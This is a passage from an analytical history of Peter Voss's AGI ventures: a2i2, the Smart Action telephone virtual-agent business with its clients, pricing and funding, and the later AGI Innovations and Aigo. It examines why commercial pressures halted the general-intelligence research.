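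When Voss gave the dates, outsiders had no good way to judge them because a2i2 had published no test results to support them. In 2006 he told readers not to be surprised if they found no evidence for his claims in the AI literature, as most researchers worked in narrow fields. This explains why other people's papers were of little help, but not why his own company had published no scores.

a2i2 could have produced some without giving away its algorithms. It could have reported, for instance, how many examples its engine needed before it recognized a new object. Two such figures a year apart would have given investors and recruits some idea of the rate of progress. Without them, they had to rely on Voss's judgment, and he was asking some of them to work mainly for shares whose value depended on his being right. There is no sign that he was insincere. He gave much the same answer for at least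 five years, to audiences of futurists as well as to people he hoped to hire.

A shortage of money and staff may explain why a2i2 missed its own target, particularly if it never assembled the team described in 2005. It is a weaker excuse for the broader forecast. Voss had argued that nobody could prevent AGI because too many people around the world already had the essential information, so by his reasoning someone else should have built it even if a2i2 ran out of money. The forecast of about 2010 was also much harder to prove wrong because it depended on funding, and Voss didn't say how much would be enough.

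## The telephone product and its effect on the research

Around 2008, a2i2 had a prototype of a personal assistant. To turn it into something it could sell, the team removed about two thirds of its abilities. The rest became the virtual agent, a program that talks with callers by telephone. Removing so much made commercial sense, since each extra ability has to be tested and can make a call go wrong. Voss launched Smart Action to sell the agent to companies that handle a lot of customer calls. He told Boom Room that the technology could by then think, reason and learn like a person "to some limited extent".

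Sources disagree on whether the launch was in 2008 or 2009. Lifeboat Foundation gives 2008. Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth’s SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers* says that Voss founded the company in 2009, in a small apartment near Los Angeles. Tom Lewis, a later chief executive, also gave 2009 in AI Business' *How SmartAction is revolutionising Voice Self Service with IVA* (2015), but he was referring to the product's launch with its first client. Voss probably set up the company in 2008 and put the product into use the next year. In April 2010 he told an interviewer that the oldest clients had been live for about nine months, or since about July 2009.

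The agents competed with interactive voice response (IVR), the automated systems that ask callers to press a key or say a word from a menu. A virtual agent could remember what a caller had said earlier in the call and what had happened in previous calls. Someone who rang on Monday about a missing parcel wouldn't have to explain the problem again on Wednesday. The agent could also keep several hypotheses about what it had heard. If a city sounded like either Austin or Boston, it could keep both until the caller gave a ZIP code. The fuzzy matching in the 2002 design worked similarly.

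An outside supplier provided the speech recognition and telephony for Smart Action's system, and a2i2's software worked out what the caller's words meant and how to respond. So how well a call went depended partly on how accurately the supplier's software recognized those words.

### Clients, prices and investors in 2010

Voss gave the fullest figures for the business in the April 2010 interview. Smart Action had about 20 clients but was still developing agents for half of them. It billed by the minute and charged 15 to 25% of what a human call center would cost.

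That saving depends on the agent finishing every call. Suppose it finishes only 60% of them, and passes the rest to people after using as many minutes as a person would have needed. The client then pays $15,000 to $25,000 for the agent and $40,000 for the people, or $55,000 to $65,000 in total. On the same assumptions, and leaving aside any harm from annoying customers, the client breaks even if the agent finishes 15 to 25% of the calls, so even a fairly limited agent could be worth buying.

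Voss also said he had raised about $10 million from private and angel investors. If that covers both companies since December 2001, it averages about $1.2 million a year. Salaries for 25 engineers would have come to $2 million a year at the rate assumed earlier, so a2i2 probably never had the team it advertised for in 2005, or didn't keep it for long.

### The evidence from customers

Trade publications confirm that Smart Action had customers by the summer of 2009. One was Motivational Fulfillment and Logistics Services, which handles orders and deliveries for other companies, according to socalTECH's *SmartAction Signs Customer* (10 August 2009). Its founder, Hal Altman, explained in Speech Technology's *Motivational Fulfillment and Logistics Services Teams with Smart Action* that the firm had used people to answer calls since 1977, but many of its clients wanted to lower their costs by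 automating routine calls. He said he chose Smart Action for its technical capabilities, low prices and promise of trouble-free service, but he gave no figures for how well the product worked.

Eleven days later, socalTECH's *Smart Action Signs Customer* (2009) reported a deal with Technology for Business Corporation, which had built the agents into its own product for hospitals, hotels, schools and government offices. This was a different kind of endorsement, because the firm was staking its own reputation with customers on the software. Both reports describe Richard Koffler as the head of Smart Action. Voss was chief executive by January 2012. Lifeboat Foundation's statement that Voss ran the company until 2013 omits Koffler's time as head, which covered at least part of the company's first year or two.

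Voss's clients also included a project at the University of California, San Diego, which used automated calls to collect information about illness among schoolchildren. This was very probably the hotline described in KPBS's *School Absence Hotline Helps Track Sick Students* (2009). Parents at Monterey Ridge Elementary School in Poway, who had previously called or left a message when a child was sick, now answered prerecorded questions about temperature, rashes, sore throats and runny noses. The system could show whether the sick children were siblings or shared a class, a grade or a building, which might reveal the start of an outbreak. California Healthline's *California School Tests New System on Reporting Illness* adds that the system passed the data to public health officials.

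The school's principal, Richard Newman, told KPBS that he had known very little about why his students were absent, and could now tell whether they had a cold, had the flu or were on vacation. Other principals had asked him for the same system. This is better evidence than a sales announcement, but it shows more about how useful the survey was than about how intelligent the software was. KPBS doesn't mention Smart Action. It credits the system to David Kirsh, a professor at the university who had a $200,000 grant from the National Institutes of Health.

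NIH's grant record doesn't mention the company either. The project began in September 2007, probably before Smart Action existed. Kirsh's team proposed a questionnaire in VoiceXML, a standard language for scripting telephone dialogues, and may have hired Smart Action later to run or improve the calls. The team also planned to evaluate the system's feasibility, validity and potential usefulness. If that evaluation covered Smart Action's software, it would be the closest thing to an independent test of a virtual agent.

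The company made stronger claims for its product. SmartAction (2012), a press release about a trade magazine's award, promised "proven higher completion rates" at about a quarter of the cost of live agents. The price is consistent with the top of the range Voss had given in 2010, but the release gives no completion rate and doesn't name the systems being compared. The magazine's publisher praised the return clients had received, also without giving a figure.

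By 2015 Smart Action was working with Hyundai and Royal Caribbean, and Lewis told AI Business that it had grown by nearly 60% in a year. He also said that its automated agents scored about the same as people in most of the company's satisfaction surveys. The surveys may have compared agents on easy calls with people on hard ones, since Lewis recommended automating simpler calls and leaving those that needed empathy or persuasion to people.

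This is good evidence of a useful narrow product, since large companies don't usually keep paying for a telephone system that fails most of their callers. But these customers were buying help with particular kinds of call, such as scheduling appointments, which a program can handle without being able to learn an unrelated job. According to the 2012 release, the agents contained "artificial general intelligence", a much larger claim than the customers could confirm.

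Voss has suggested testing an AGI by whether it can learn a new job as easily as a person can. He told Boom Room that a person who joins a call center reads the manuals, listens to some calls, gets instructions and starts work, and knows when to ask a supervisor for help. Lewis said in 2015 that Smart Action typically needed four to six weeks to launch an application, much less than many of its competitors. Its staff then met the client every week and kept tuning the application throughout the contract. This was probably excellent service, but Smart Action's staff were doing much of the learning. In the 2002 plan, customers were supposed to train the engine themselves.

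### Why the research stopped

Voss had hoped that profits from Smart Action would pay for work on AGI. He also hoped that a better engine would make the agents better, and that the researchers would learn what to improve from problems in real calls.

By April 2010, Voss said the research was largely on hold. The pause may have begun with a shortage of engineers, since Smart Action had been serving its first clients for less than a year and had about as many agents in development as in use, but it was not temporary. When he announced his next research company in 2014, Futurism quoted him as saying that AGI research had been "essentially halted". He still thought the commercial work had helped to validate the company's approach, but it had moved the focus entirely to solutions for particular customers.

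He explained to Emerj that putting human knowledge into a system by hand is "always quicker and cheaper" when a customer wants good results. In one of Lewis's examples, the agent on a scheduling call could understand "next Tuesday" without asking for the date. A programmer can write a rule for that in an afternoon, while getting an engine to learn from experience how people talk about time might take months and might not work at all. The client sees the same result and pays the same price per minute either way, so a company with a contract to fulfill will write the rule.

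This also explains why the product and the engine were likely to help each other less than hoped. Lewis said that improvements to the core software reached every application, so work on the engine, at least, seems to have helped the product. But a rule about Tuesdays doesn't make an engine better at learning, and thousands of such rules can produce a very good telephone agent without advancing the research. Voss had warned of this danger in 2002.

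The company did face commercial pressure, but Voss's account leaves out that it chose hand-written rules because the engine's learning wasn't yet good enough to compete with them. If the engine of 2008 had learned quickly from a trainer, teaching it would have been cheaper than writing rules by hand for each new client. Voss comes close to conceding this limitation in the same interview, where he says that narrow applications are more effective until a system gets close to human-level intelligence. His view that commercial use validated the approach is hard to accept, because the use that made money was the one that relied less on general learning.

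Selling software doesn't always push a company toward narrow products. The makers of large language models sell the same model for writing, programming and customer service, and an improvement to it can help all of those customers. Their models became good enough to sell for many purposes before they could match people at everything. a2i2's engine evidently wasn't good enough to sell for many purposes when the company needed income.

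### A separate research company

Voss's remedy was to keep research and customers apart. He formed AGI Innovations, also known as AGi3, in 2013 according to Lifeboat Foundation, or early in 2014 according to Futurism. It had $4 million in funding and a 30-month project to combine a2i2's earlier results in a new engine, covering natural language understanding, its connection to perception, and metacognition. Spread over the 30 months, the funding came to $1.6 million a year, probably somewhat more than a2i2 and Smart Action had spent on average before 2010.

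It is unclear how much of this money came from the telephone business. Emerj reports that Voss used the older company's success to fund the new one, and still needed the telephone work to keep the research going. That would mean his original plan had partly succeeded, though with the research in a different company. Voss gave Boom Room a different account in 2026, saying that Smart Action's investors hadn't shared his ambition to reach human-level AI, "so we sold that company", and that he then started a new one. The two accounts could both be true if he sold only part of his stake at first, or if he used the proceeds of the sale for research, but neither Emerj nor Voss says that this happened.

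The separation stopped customers from interrupting the researchers, but the new company still had investors, and Voss says they also wanted a commercial product "sooner rather than later". Investors in a research company normally get no return until the company sells something or is bought. To protect the work for longer, Voss would have needed a donor, or investors who had agreed from the start to wait.

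### Aigo and the sale of Smart Action

AGI Innovations produced another personal assistant, Aigo, and Voss founded a company of that name in 2017. Voss and Jovanović treat Aigo as a continuation of a2i2. Like a2i2, it went from a prototype assistant to automated customer service, using the hand-written rules that Voss later called a trap. Money was again a problem, and in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Peter Voss, Founder & CEO of Aigo AI*, from about 2020, he named fundraising as the company's biggest challenge. He was raising money for a product that used no machine learning when most of the industry did.

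Aigo's best-known customer was the retailer 1-800-Flowers. Voss told Earley Information Science that the work began with a single chat application that told customers where their orders were. He said it grew to five channels, including telephone and text messages, and to about a hundred applications across the group's twelve companies. The applications shared one store of knowledge, so a customer could start on the telephone and continue in chat without repeating everything. This is broader than anything Voss described for Smart Action in 2010, but it all served one retail group, and he didn't say how much of each new application the system learned by itself.

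Smart Action continued without Voss and eventually moved to Fort Worth, Texas. On 10 July 2024, Capacity, a customer-service software company in St. Louis, announced that it had bought Smart Action and CereProc, a Scottish maker of synthetic voices, on confidential terms (Capacity, 2024). Capacity wanted Smart Action's virtual agents for contact centers. Its announcement doesn't mention general intelligence or say whether any of a2i2's original software was still in use.

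A few months later, Voss put Aigo's commercial business on hold and returned to AGI research. He told Boom Room that he did this partly because of new interest in AGI, which had been very hard to raise money for twenty years earlier. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss writes that the commercial version of his technology has brought in more than $100 million in revenue. He doesn't say over how many years, or whether the total includes Smart Action. Because the figure is revenue rather than profit, it doesn't show how much money was available for research.

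By early 2026 Aigo had a team of 12, most of whom had worked on the project for at least eight years. About half were AI psychologists, who now wrote lessons and tests for the system. Voss said that training it so far had taken less than ten person-years of work and no spending on cloud computing. He was looking for a strategic partner and about 50 more people, and expected that with them the system would reach adult-level intelligence in 18 to 24 months. In his much earlier conversation with Emerj, he had mentioned 18 months and three years as possible timelines for useful near-human AGI.

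Aigo also has to persuade partners that AGI has not yet been achieved. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.
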